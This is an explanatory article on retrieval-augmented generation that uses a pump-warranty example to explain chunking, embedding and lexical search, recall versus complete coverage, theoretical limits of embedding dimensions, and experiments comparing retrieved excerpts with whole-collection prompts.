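# Retrieval-augmented generation as a control on what a language model sees: prompt size, exposure and missed context

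## How retrieval chooses what goes into the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a search engine and a large language model. The search engine picks a few passages from a document collection, a program pastes them into the prompt (the text that the model receives as input), and the model writes its answer from the prompt. Companies use RAG to answer questions about manuals, contracts and records that weren't in any model's training data. Because the model receives only the selected passages, the prompt stays short and most of the data isn't exposed to the model, but the model also can't use a passage that the search missed.

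### One question, step by step

Suppose a firm that makes industrial pumps keeps 5,000 documents, and a support engineer asks, "Does the warranty still cover a repair for error TS-999 on a two-year-old pump?" The answer depends on three passages. The service manual lists a failed pressure sensor as the cause of TS-999. Clause 4.2 of the warranty terms covers sensors for 36 months. A later notice contains the sentence "The period in clause 4.2 is now twelve months for all units." So the answer is no, but anyone who has only the manual and the warranty terms will answer yes. A question like this, whose answer combines facts from two or more passages, is called a multi-hop question.

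Before the engineer types anything, a program has split every document into chunks, the pieces that the system indexes and retrieves. Chunks usually run to a few hundred tokens, according to Anthropic's 2024 guide *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*. Tokens are the units of text that models read and providers charge for. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. If the pump maker's documents average 8,000 tokens and its chunks 800, as Anthropic assumes in a cost estimate, the corpus (the whole searchable collection) contains 40 million tokens in 50,000 chunks.

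Splitting a document into chunks can remove the context needed to understand them. Anthropic gives the example of a chunk from a financial filing, "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which identifies neither the company nor the quarter. The pump maker's notice is a worse case, since it contains none of the words "pump", "sensor" or "TS-999". To address this, Anthropic has a model write 50 to 100 tokens of explanation for each chunk and attaches them to the chunk before indexing.

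Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meaning lie close together. When the question arrives, the model embeds it too, and the search ranks the chunks by their closeness to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the question and the chunk, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against a chunk at (1, 0). The measure is older than neural embeddings, and Yannakoudakis (2018) applies it to lists of weighted word counts in *Lecture 6*. Neural embeddings can also match "broken transducer" to "failed sensor", though the phrases share no words. They are less dependable on exact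 strings. Anthropic warns that an embedding search for "Error code TS-999" may return material about error codes in general and miss the one chunk that contains that code.

Lexical search, which matches shared words, handles the code easily. Its standard scoring formula, BM25, raises a chunk's score for each query word it contains, and raises it more for words that are rare in the corpus. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula corrects for length so that chunks don't rank higher just for being long. TS-999 is among the rarest strings, so the manual entry ranks first. The notice does not move up, because it shares almost no words with the question except "the" and "for".

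Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results, which is called hybrid search. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a chunk 1/(c + r) points for appearing at rank r in a list, where c is a constant, and adds up its points across the lists. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (Saragadam and Sharma, 2026) describes a hybrid system at the telecom company Vodafone Idea. The paper reports that embeddings alone often do poorly on queries that mix technical terms with vendors' acronyms, or that require reasoning across sections far apart in a document. Besides searching with embeddings and BM25, the system uses a table of links between related items to add the neighbours of what it has found. This would retrieve the amendment needed for the pump question if a person or program had recorded a link to it from clause 4.2.

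Comparing a question with 50,000 embeddings is fast, but comparing it with many millions is slow, so large systems use an approximate index. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (2016) introduced one type, the Hierarchical Navigable Small World graph, which links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. The search follows these links towards the question and compares it with only a small fraction of the corpus. It can stop at a close chunk without reaching the closest one, so the index causes some misses in addition to those caused by poor embeddings.

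The last sorting step is reranking, in which a model takes the question and one chunk together and scores how well they fit. A reranker can judge more finely than an embedding search, because the embedding model encodes each chunk before anyone asks the question. But it needs a separate computation for every pair, which rules out running it over the whole corpus. Anthropic's pipeline reranked the top 150 chunks and kept 20, so a chunk initially ranked 140th could still reach the prompt, but any chunk ranked below 150th could not.

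A program then combines the k highest-ranked chunks (the top-k) with the question and some instructions. Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 chunks and found that 20 worked best, but warned that more text can distract a model. If the pump maker uses five, the prompt holds the manual entry, clause 4.2 and three chunks about other error codes. That is about 4,000 tokens of company text, or one ten-thousandth of the corpus. The model answers that TS-999 means a failed sensor, that sensors have 36 months of cover, and that the repair is therefore free. Both premises have sources in the prompt that the engineer could check, but the conclusion is wrong. The error is silent because nothing in the prompt or the answer shows that a third relevant passage exists.

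### Where the method came from

The name dates from 2020, when Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a retriever to a text generator at Facebook AI Research and two universities. Their corpus was Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One neural network embedded the chunks, another embedded the question, and an approximate index found the 5 or 10 best matches during training. The generator, BART, had 400 million parameters, tiny by present standards. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

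p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the chunks z in the top-k

The first factor is the retriever's weight for the chunk, and the second is the generator's probability of the answer given that chunk. The formula uses "≈" because an exact sum would include all 21 million chunks, and this one includes only the top k. Any other chunk is left out, however much it would have changed the answer.

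On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, this version gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and the question encoder together, whereas many later systems paste chunks into the prompt of a general-purpose model and rely on its ability to use them.

Lewis and colleagues wanted a memory that people could inspect, and could update by swapping the index. Confidentiality played no part, since the index held text from Wikipedia, which is public. Prompt size wasn't their main concern either, but it soon became a practical reason to use RAG. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. According to Google's *Long context*, earlier models had windows of only 8,000 tokens, and RAG was adopted rapidly largely because of such limits.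 It reports that windows then grew to 32,000, 128,000 and finally 1 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of a 2026 model, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* compares five models, and even the cheapest has a window of 1 million tokens.

Small collections no longer need retrieval to fit in the prompt. In 2024 Anthropic advised developers with less than 200,000 tokens of material, about 500 pages, to put all of it into the prompt. Retrieval is still necessary for large collections, such as the pump maker's 40 million tokens, which would fill a million-token window forty times, or the Wikipedia of the 2020 experiment, whose 2.1 billion words come to roughly three billion tokens. Where both approaches are possible, the choice depends on cost, accuracy and exposure.

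### Recall, precision and complete coverage

To measure how well a search did, someone first has to mark the passages that a question needs. These are the gold passages. Call the set of them G, and call the set of the k highest-ranked chunks R. Then

recall@k = (number of passages in both G and R) / (number of passages in G)

precision@k = (number of passages in both G and R) / k

Recall is the share of the needed material that the search returned, and precision is the share of the returned material that was needed. For the pump question G has three members, and the top five contain two of them. Recall@5 is therefore 2/3 and precision@5 is 2/5. (Even a perfect search could not have exceeded a precision of 3/5, because only three relevant passages exist to fill the five places.)

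A plain count of correct decisions would be useless here because, as the information retrieval textbook hosted by Stanford NLP explains, nearly all documents are irrelevant in almost every search. A search that returned nothing for the pump question would classify 49,997 of the 50,000 chunks correctly.

As k grows, recall rises or stays level, reaching 1 when the search returns the whole corpus, while precision usually falls. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* describes the resulting curve as a saw-tooth, because each irrelevant result lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, while each relevant one raises both. The best balance depends on the searcher's task. The textbook contrasts people browsing the web, who want a good first page and care little about the rest, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who tolerate poor results so as not to miss anything. A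 language model fits neither description well. It can take in far more text than a web user will, but *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, points out that irrelevant passages can mislead it into false answers, so raising k to improve recall can also make answers worse.

For multi-hop questions recall has a further defect, which is that it awards partial credit. A recall of 2/3 sounds like two thirds of an answer, and in the pump case it produced the opposite of the right one. Complete coverage gives no partial credit:

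complete coverage@k = (number of questions with every gold passage in the top k) / (number of questions)

The pump question adds nothing to the numerator, exactly as if the search had found none of its three passages.

The two measures can differ widely. Anthropic reported its 2024 results as 1 minus recall@20, the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20, averaged over code, fiction and scientific papers. With embeddings alone, the figure was 5.7%. Adding explanatory context to the chunks before embedding lowered it to 3.7%, adding BM25 on the same enriched chunks lowered it to 2.9%, and adding reranking lowered it to 1.9%. If misses were independent, a per-passage miss rate of 5.7% would mean that about 16% of questions needing three passages were missing at least one, and a rate of 1.9% would mean nearly 6% were. Real misses are not independent, and they are most common for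 passages like the notice, whose wording has little to do with the question.

All three measures also depend on what "needed" means. A text is relevant if it bears on what the person wants to know, and matching words are only a clue to that. A University of Cambridge course on information retrieval gives the example of a sentence about a speech whose "heart" was an "attack" on the wine lobby over red and white wine and drunk driving. The sentence closely matches the wording of a search about wine and heart attacks, but it is no use to someone with a question about health.

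### Permission and relevance

So far the pipeline has selected chunks only by their relevance to the question. A company system also has to select by permission, using an access filter. This is a rule that runs outside the model and removes documents the user may not see.

Suppose the pump maker's corpus also contains a confidential memo to the board about the failure rate of its pressure sensors. The memo is highly relevant to the engineer's question and may well outrank the warranty terms. Relevance ranking doesn't protect the memo and, if anything, makes it more likely to be exposed, because the more closely a secret relates to the question, the higher it ranks. Ranking does limit how much text reaches the model, since only five of the 50,000 chunks are sent for each question. But the person asking can change which five are sent by rewording the question, so only the access filter can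 reliably keep the memo from this engineer.

If the filter wrongly admits the memo, confidential text enters the prompt, and the model may repeat it to someone with no right to see it. If the ranking puts the notice in sixth place, nobody learns anything they shouldn't, but the answer lacks a fact it needed. The first error is easier to find afterwards, because a firm that keeps its prompts can search them for the memo, while a prompt missing the notice looks like any other. A tester can also usually check the filter against an access list that records who may see each document, but there is no such list for relevance, which changes with every question.

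Each selection can also err in the other direction. A filter that is too strict hides the notice from an engineer who is allowed to see it, which affects the answer in the same way as a poor ranking. A ranking that is too generous adds chunks the user was already allowed to see, but they use tokens and can distract the model.

### Three ways to the same wrong answer

The engineer who reads that the repair is free of charge cannot tell from the answer what went wrong. In this example, the cause was a retrieval miss, since the notice was in the corpus but the search did not return it. A better embedding model, a link between documents or a larger k might have helped.

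The notice might instead have gone out as an email that nobody added to the corpus, in which case no improvement to the search would change the outcome. Lewis and colleagues similarly found that some questions in one of their test datasets could not be answered from Wikipedia alone. The remedy is to add the missing document or, failing that, to have the model abstain, which means stating that it cannot answer from what it received.

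The notice might instead have been in the prompt, and the model misread or overlooked it. Wang and colleagues note that models can answer wrongly even from perfect sources, and that they may do worse when the useful passage sits in the middle of irrelevant ones. In that case, recall was 1 and coverage was complete, so the fault lies with the model or with how the program arranged the prompt.

Someone who knows about the notice can tell these cases apart by looking for it first in the prompt and then in the corpus. Checking only whether the answers are correct can miss retrieval failures. On Natural Questions, the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved chunks contained the answer. Some of those correct answers may have come from clues in the chunks, and others from facts the generator learned in training.

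## Theoretical limits on what a search can return

The more passages a question needs, the less likely a search is to find them all. If a question needs m passages and the search finds each independently with probability p, it finds all of them with probability p^m. At p = 0.9, that is 0.81 for two passages and about 0.66 for four, so a search with 90% recall would miss at least one passage for about a third of questions that need four.

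Without independence, the chance of finding all four passages at p = 0.9 can be anything from 0.6 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if the search always finds either all four or none, as might happen when they are neighbouring chunks of one manual. It is 0.6 if misses never coincide, because each passage is then missed on a different tenth of the questions.

Coverage is higher than p^m when some questions are harder than others. Suppose each question needs four passages. In half of the questions every passage is certain to be found, and in the other half each passage has a 0.8 chance. Recall still averages 0.9, but coverage is 0.70. Coverage is lower than p^m when the passages for a single question differ in difficulty. If three are certain to be found and the fourth has a 0.6 chance, recall again averages 0.9, but coverage is only 0.6. The pump question follows this second pattern, because the notice is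 harder to find than the other passages. Average recall therefore can't be converted into coverage without knowing where the misses fall, and experiments on multi-hop questions directly count the questions for which every passage was retrieved.

An embedding search ranks all the needed passages first only if the question's embedding is closer to each of them than to any other passage in the corpus. For some combinations of passages, there may be no embedding that meets this condition.

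### Counting the sets that a search can return

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a condition for such points to exist. They take n documents whose embeddings v₁, …, vₙ have length 1 and d entries, where d is the dimension. A question's embedding u also has length 1, and document i scores u · vᵢ. The search can return a set S of k documents with margin γ if some u scores every document in S at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The margin matters in practice because rounding, compression and small changes of wording all shift the scores a little. If the search can return every set of k documents with margin γ, then

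d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. With fewer dimensions than this, at least one set is out of reach at that margin, however anyone words the question.

The proof fits small balls into a large one:

1. Take two different sets, S and T, with a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. The question u_S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the question u_T scores j above i by at least 2γ.
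2. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ.
3. Both document embeddings have length 1, so vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2. The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around all the question embeddings therefore don't overlap, and every one of them lies inside a ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power d. The large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones, which is (1 + 1/γ)^d. There is one small ball for each of the C(n, k) sets, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

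With γ = 0.1, the denominator is log 11, or about 2.40 using natural logarithms. A million documents can form about 3 × 10^53 sets of ten. The logarithm of that number is about 123, and dividing it by 2.40 gives a minimum of 52 dimensions. For sets of 100, there are about 10^442 possibilities, and the minimum rises to 425. According to Weller and colleagues, most embeddings in web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions and the largest in research have about 4,096, so existing embeddings can have enough dimensions to meet both minimums. For sets of 1,000, the minimum is 3,296.

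Weller and colleagues argue that real systems need several times the minimum. To test this, they dropped the language model and let an optimiser move the embeddings freely until every pair of documents was the top two results for some question. For 100 documents, the optimiser needed more than 18 dimensions, compared with the formula's minimum of 4. They fitted a cubic curve to such results and extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions stop being enough for all pairs at about 4 million documents, and 4,096 at about 250 million.

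### LIMIT, a simple task that embedding models fail

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to test whether embedding models fail on ordinary language. Each of its 50,000 documents lists fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 questions has the form "who likes X", and exactly two documents answer it. All the answers come from just 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give each question its own pair. The other 49,954 documents are not relevant to any question.

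The task is simple, but the embedding models found less than 20% of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, puts recall@100 at 19% for the best of them, Promptriever, 16% for GritLM and about 10% for Google's Gemini Embeddings. BM25 came close to a perfect score. Even when the corpus was reduced to the 46 relevant documents, none of the embedding models reached full recall in their top 20 results.

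BM25 did well because the questions repeat the documents' words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and it dropped below most of the embedding models. Qwen3 Embedding, one of these models, had its score fall by 38.9%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, received all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly. The best embedding model, with two places to fill, found less than 60% of the relevant documents. The evidence was easy to use for a model that could see it, and the loss came from the search. (Forty-six lists of likes are a very small corpus, though, so the result doesn't show that a model could read 50,000 documents equally well.)

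### How many dimensions are enough

The bound gives a minimum number of dimensions, so a failure on LIMIT is evidence for it only if the models have too few dimensions for the task. The models tested have between 1,024 and 4,096, which is more than enough. The counting argument works for any collection of different answer sets of equal size, and it requires only three dimensions for LIMIT's 1,000 sets. Weller and colleagues' optimiser fitted the 46-document version into 12.

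Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, make a general version of this objection. An older mathematical result implies that, if any positive difference in score is sufficient, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to return every set of k documents from a corpus of any size. Five dimensions are therefore enough for LIMIT's pairs, where k = 2. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, likewise prove that the number of dimensions needed is proportional to k and doesn't depend on the number of documents.

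A short construction shows how so few dimensions can represent so many sets, if embeddings may have any length. Each document gets its own number t and the embedding (t, t², …, t^2k). For a chosen set of k documents with numbers t₁, …, t_k, the polynomial −(t − t₁)² ⋯ (t − t_k)² is zero at the chosen documents and negative at all others. If the question's embedding is made of this polynomial's coefficients, the chosen documents score highest. The constant term can be left out because it shifts all scores equally.

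The drawback is that the documents that should be returned may score only slightly higher than the rest. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a margin of (2n)^−2k (2k)^−1/4 for a construction with 2k + 1 dimensions. For pairs from a million documents, this is about 4 × 10^−26, which would be lost in the rounding of stored numbers. The paper also proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough to achieve nearly the best margin possible in any number of dimensions. Going from a million documents to a billion multiplies log n by only 1.5, which helps to explain why embeddings of about 1,000 dimensions work on very large collections.

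The proof starts from ideal embeddings in many dimensions and projects the documents at random into fewer. To check that a target set is still reachable, it flips the sign of every document embedding outside the set. A question embedding with margin m exists exactly when no weighted average of the resulting vectors is shorter than m. The projection therefore only has to preserve the lengths of these averages, and the number of dimensions this takes depends on the number of documents, not on the far larger number of questions. The theorem describes how the required number of dimensions grows, but its constants are far too large to show that 1,000 dimensions are enough for any particular corpus.

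The best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), which changes how to read Weller and colleagues' larger figures. For k = 100 it is 0.05, so no number of dimensions allows the margin of 0.1 assumed in the figure of 425. That bound is still true, but it applies to a search that can't exist. At a margin of 0.05, the same formula gives 335.

Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the free-embedding experiment with a different training objective, the sigmoid loss. The embeddings succeeded on pairs with close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The ceilings of 4 million and 250 million documents therefore come from the training objective that Weller and colleagues used, not from geometry.

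### Room in the index, failure in the query encoder

If a shortage of embedding dimensions doesn't explain the poor results on LIMIT, the cause may be the query encoder, the model that turns a question into an embedding. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested this on 20 datasets: LIMIT; the 12 categories of BRIGHT, whose questions take reasoning to match to documents; and seven datasets from BEIR, a mixed collection of search tasks. They embedded the documents and froze the index. For each question, they searched directly for the embedding that would rank the gold documents highest. The recall of that embedding is a lower bound on what they call geometric capacity, the best recall any query encoder could achieve with those document embeddings.

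The capacity was at least 95% on 17 of the 20 datasets with both DistilBERT, a small encoder with 768 dimensions, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which has 2,560. Actual query encoders did far worse. Even after fine-tuning (further training on each dataset's own questions), the Qwen model exceeded 50% recall on new questions in only three datasets. Wikum and colleagues used a strict test, allowing only as many results as there were gold documents. Recall rose when they allowed up to 100 results, but the encoders stayed below capacity.

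The ceiling is generous because the procedure uses the correct documents to choose the question's embedding. Even random document embeddings would mostly pass. With 500,000 random document embeddings in 768 dimensions, for example, a question embedding equal to the normalised sum of any five scores about 0.45 against each of them and about 0.18 against the closest other document. A capacity of 95% is therefore weak evidence that the index captures meaning well, but it does rule out lack of space as the main reason for the misses.

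The fine-tuned encoders had learned their training questions and little else, as their recall shows:

| Dataset and encoder | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT, DistilBERT | 95.7% | 14.8% |
| BRIGHT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 98.2% | 24.5% |
| LIMIT, DistilBERT | 43.9% | 4.5% |
| LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 100% | 6.8% |

Some of the gap on BRIGHT is unsurprising, since each of its categories had only 53 to 135 training questions. LIMIT had 700, all drawing on the same 46 documents, and the Qwen model still could not handle a new question of the form "who likes X". Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gap depends partly on their training set-up and that better encoders may exist.

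They also prove that a good encoder can exist and still be very hard to learn. In their construction, a question is a list of P possible keywords, each present or absent, and every document has a short binary code. A hidden rule assigns some of the keywords to each digit of a code, and the digit is 1 if an odd number of those keywords are present. The right answers are the documents whose codes are closest to the resulting code. Adding or removing one keyword can change several digits, so "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" may need entirely different documents. A small neural network can represent the rule and achieve perfect recall. But any two rules in the construction agree on a random question only as often as expected by chance, so averages over the training data barely distinguish one rule from another. If a learner can use only such averages, the number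 it needs to beat random guessing grows exponentially with P.

The restriction covers many gradient-based training methods, under conditions on their precision and on how many examples they average at a time. It doesn't cover all learning, since Wikum and colleagues show that a program that looks at individual examples can recover the rule quickly by solving linear equations. They also call the task contrived. The theorem establishes that even if an index has enough room, a suitable encoder may not be learnable. The proof doesn't address whether real questions resemble this construction.

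### One vector or many

A single embedding has to blend everything in a chunk into one point, including all the likes of a person in LIMIT. Multi-vector retrieval, also known as late interaction, keeps a separate embedding for every token. To score a document, a program takes each token of the question, finds the document token that matches it best, and averages those best matches:

score(Q, X) = (1/|Q|) Σ max (q · x), with the maximum over x in X and the sum over q in Q

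Q and X are the sets of token embeddings for the question and the document, and |Q| is the number of tokens in the question. If a question has two tokens whose best matches score 0.9 and 0.7, the document scores their average, 0.8, and its other tokens don't lower that score.

This suits LIMIT well. In Wikum and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned multi-vector model, GTE-ModernColBERT, found 99.8% of the relevant documents for held-out questions, while the single-vector Qwen model found 6.8%. On BRIGHT, whose relevant documents often share few words with the question, the multi-vector model scored lower, averaging about 18% on held-out questions compared with 24.5% for the much larger Qwen model.

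A single vector could make up for its simplicity by having more dimensions. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) gave the first proof that a single vector of the same total size as a set of vectors can't always match it. For documents with up to m vectors each, the paper constructs cases in which single vectors need at least (ε²m)^Ω(1/ε) dimensions to reproduce every multi-vector score to within ε. An existing method, MUVERA, does this with m^O(1/ε²) dimensions. Here Ω(1/ε) means at least a constant times 1/ε, and O(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε². A month later, *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (Jayaram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) raised the exponent of the lower bound to almost 1/ε², close to what MUVERA achieves. An automated system built on Google's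 Gemini models first found the proof of this stronger bound.

Search only needs to put documents in the right order, though, not score them exactly. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) shows that single vectors of modest size can rank the documents correctly in Jayaram's hard case, but it also constructs a case in which ranking itself is hard. Each question in that case has m conditions and accepts any of several values for each, as in "black or navy, and cotton or linen". Multi-vector scoring suits such questions because taking the maximum shows whether any accepted value is present, and the average falls if even one condition fails. Single vectors need a dimension that grows exponentially with m, while the size of the multi-vector representation grows only as m^6.

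These results describe growth, and the multi-vector construction is impractical even with two conditions, where its vectors have 772 million entries. Agarwal and colleagues built a usable test of the idea, ANDOR, with 50,000 invented clothing products and shopping questions that set seven to nine conditions. Jina Embeddings v4 can represent text with one vector or many, which allowed a comparison within one model. After joint fine-tuning, recall@2 was about twice as high with many vectors as with one, and recall@100 was 62% higher. But each test question has two relevant products, so five dimensions would in principle be enough here too, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. The exponential theorem therefore doesn't explain the measured gap, which concerns what models learn from text.

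Agarwal and colleagues also think fine-tuning can close much of the gap on LIMIT, citing experiments by Archish S and colleagues. Others had less success with it. Wikum and colleagues reached the 6.8% mentioned earlier, and Weller and colleagues trained a model on LIMIT-style examples but raised its recall@10 from near zero to only 2.8%.

Multi-vector search also needs storage that grows with the number of tokens, and its scoring takes more computation than cosine similarity, according to *NeoMME* (2026), a paper on an encoder for text and images. GTE-ModernColBERT stores 128 numbers per token, so the pump maker's 40 million tokens would need about 5 billion numbers. That is a hundred times as many as storing one 1,024-dimensional embedding for each of the 50,000 chunks.

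### What follows for an ordinary corpus

The pump maker's search uses far more dimensions than the bound requires. Its chunks form about 2 × 10^13 sets of three, and Weller and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 13 dimensions for returning every one of them with a margin of 0.1. Exceeding that minimum doesn't guarantee success, but the bound gives no reason to expect failure at 1,024 dimensions. The search missed the notice because of the notice's wording, which the theorems don't cover because relevance in them is an arbitrary table of which documents answer which questions.

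Theorems about top-k sets also set a stricter task than RAG does, because they require the k relevant documents to fill the first k places exactly. A RAG system can send 20 chunks to the model and succeed if the three it needs are among them. Weller and colleagues have no bound for searches that are allowed some mistakes, and they can't tell in advance which combinations will fail.

Geometry is a more plausible obstacle when a question has very many relevant documents. If the engineer asks for every report of a failed pressure sensor and there are 400, no embedding of any dimension can separate every set of that size from the other reports by a score gap of more than about 0.05. Consistent with this, Wikum and colleagues measured the lowest capacity on a BEIR dataset about COVID-19 with an average of 494 gold documents per question. Even the ideal question embedding found only 49% of those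 documents with DistilBERT and 74% with Qwen.

Corpora in which almost any two documents might belong together are another candidate. In advice published by VentureBeat, the LIMIT researchers give the example of a search through proposed code changes, where for any two proposals, some edit probably concerns both. They also suggest treating it as a warning sign when a system keeps finding one of the relevant documents and missing the rest. That sign is ambiguous, because the encoders that Wikum and colleagues tested missed most of their documents even though the index had ample room.

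The difference affects the choice of remedy. Larger embeddings help if the current ones are too small, but *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) found diminishing returns even on tasks that resembled the training data, and worse results on some other tasks. A firm with a sample of questions and their gold passages can run Wikum and colleagues' procedure on its own index. If some question embedding would have retrieved the missing passages, the firm should look first at the query encoder, or add a lexical search that doesn't depend on it.

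## Experiments comparing retrieved excerpts with the whole collection

Long-context prompting puts the whole collection in the prompt, which rules out retrieval misses. However, a firm then pays for a much longer prompt with every question, shows the model all of the text, and relies on the model to find the evidence.

### The price of sending every manual

In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on questions much like the pump engineer's. The 162 questions concern the safe use of three machines: a manual mill (51 questions), a computer-controlled lathe (51) and a robot arm that works alongside people (60). Experts validated the reference answers, some of which draw on one section of a manual and others on several.

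Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered every question three times, once from chunks found by embedding search, once from chunks found by lexical search, and once from the full text of all three manuals. A larger model, GPT-5 Pro, then graded the 972 answers.

| | Whole manuals | Embedding search | Lexical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, GPT-5.4 mini | 75.9% | 67.3% | 62.3% |
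| Correct, GPT-5.4 nano | 70.4% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Average input tokens | 247,754 | 8,399 | 8,569 |
| Average cost per question | $0.1181 | $0.0045 | $0.0046 |
| Median latency | 2.82 s | 4.00 s | 3.63 s |

Across both models, 73.1% of answers were correct with the whole manuals and 65.4% with embedding search. There were 324 pairs of answers, one for each question and model. In 52 pairs, only the answer using the whole manuals was correct, and in 27, only the one using embedding search was. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about once in 200 times (p = 0.0049), though the test treats the two models' answers to the same question as independent, which they probably aren't.

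The long prompts were no slower. Mean latency was 4.69 seconds with the whole manuals and 5.40 seconds with embedding search, and the difference was not statistically significant. The time spent searching may offset the time needed to process the extra text.

The difference in cost comes almost entirely from input tokens. GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.75 per million of them, so the whole manuals cost about $0.186 per question and the retrieved chunks about $0.006. Averaged over both models, and with output included, the whole manuals cost 26 times as much. Dividing the extra cost by the gain in accuracy gives the price of each extra correct answer:

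($0.1181 − $0.0045) / (0.731 − 0.654) ≈ $1.48

The price is about $2.07 for mini alone and about $0.71 for nano. Either price is low when a wrong answer could lead someone to reach into a moving robot, but high for a help desk that gets thousands of routine questions a day.

These figures assume that the provider charges full price for the manuals every time. With prompt caching, a provider stores its processed version of a prompt's opening and gives a discount when another prompt soon begins with the same text. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) report in *Beyond the Context Window* that OpenAI charges 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens in its GPT-5 series. Hamilton and colleagues inserted the manuals in the same order each time, so their prompts would suit caching if the question came last. At that discount, the whole manuals would cost about 1.2 cents per question, less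 than three times as much as embedding search, and each extra correct answer would cost about 10 cents. But the provider would still charge full price for the first question after a long gap and for everything in the prompt after an edited page.

Caching doesn't help when a collection is too large for the context window. Even if the window were large enough, sending the pump maker's 40 million tokens would cost $30 per question at GPT-5.4 mini's full price. Embedding the same text once would cost 80 cents at the $0.02 per million tokens that Hamilton and colleagues paid.

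The accuracy figures are probably a little low for all three approaches. Some reference answers rely on facts that aren't in the manuals' text, and the judge marked models wrong when they correctly responded that they couldn't determine the answer.

### Finding some of the evidence or all of it

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) recorded which passages their search had missed, which the manuals study didn't do. Their method, evidence-based generation, requires a model to cite the lines that support its answer, so they can check the answer and its evidence separately.

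In one test, Banerjee and colleagues used MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark of 609 news articles containing about 1.2 million tokens. Each question has two to four gold facts, spread over different articles. The team split the articles into 6,296 overlapping chunks of 256 tokens and ranked them by embedding similarity. The top ten chunks contained at least one gold fact for 82% of the 2,255 questions, but every gold fact for only 19%. For questions that chain facts together to identify something, the top ten contained every gold fact 8% of the time.

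For 63% of questions, the difference between 82% and 19%, the prompt would contain only some of the evidence, as in the pump example.

Banerjee and colleagues then had three models answer a pilot sample of 50 of these questions. On this sample, complete coverage was 28% with ten chunks, 58% with 50 and 90% with 200. (The ten chunks held 49.6% of the individual facts, so the product rule would have given at most 25%.) The table compares answers from ten chunks, answers from 200 chunks and answers from a long prompt of about 58,000 tokens:

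| Model | Ten chunks | 200 chunks | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% |

The comparison between retrieval and long-context prompting was unfair, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. The search had to find the evidence among all 609 articles, while the long prompt contained every article with a gold fact and only 20 others. Assembling that prompt required knowing which articles were the right ones, and a user with a new question doesn't know that. The gap of 26 to 34 points at ten chunks therefore includes the whole difficulty of finding the right articles. With only 50 questions, a score of 60% also has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

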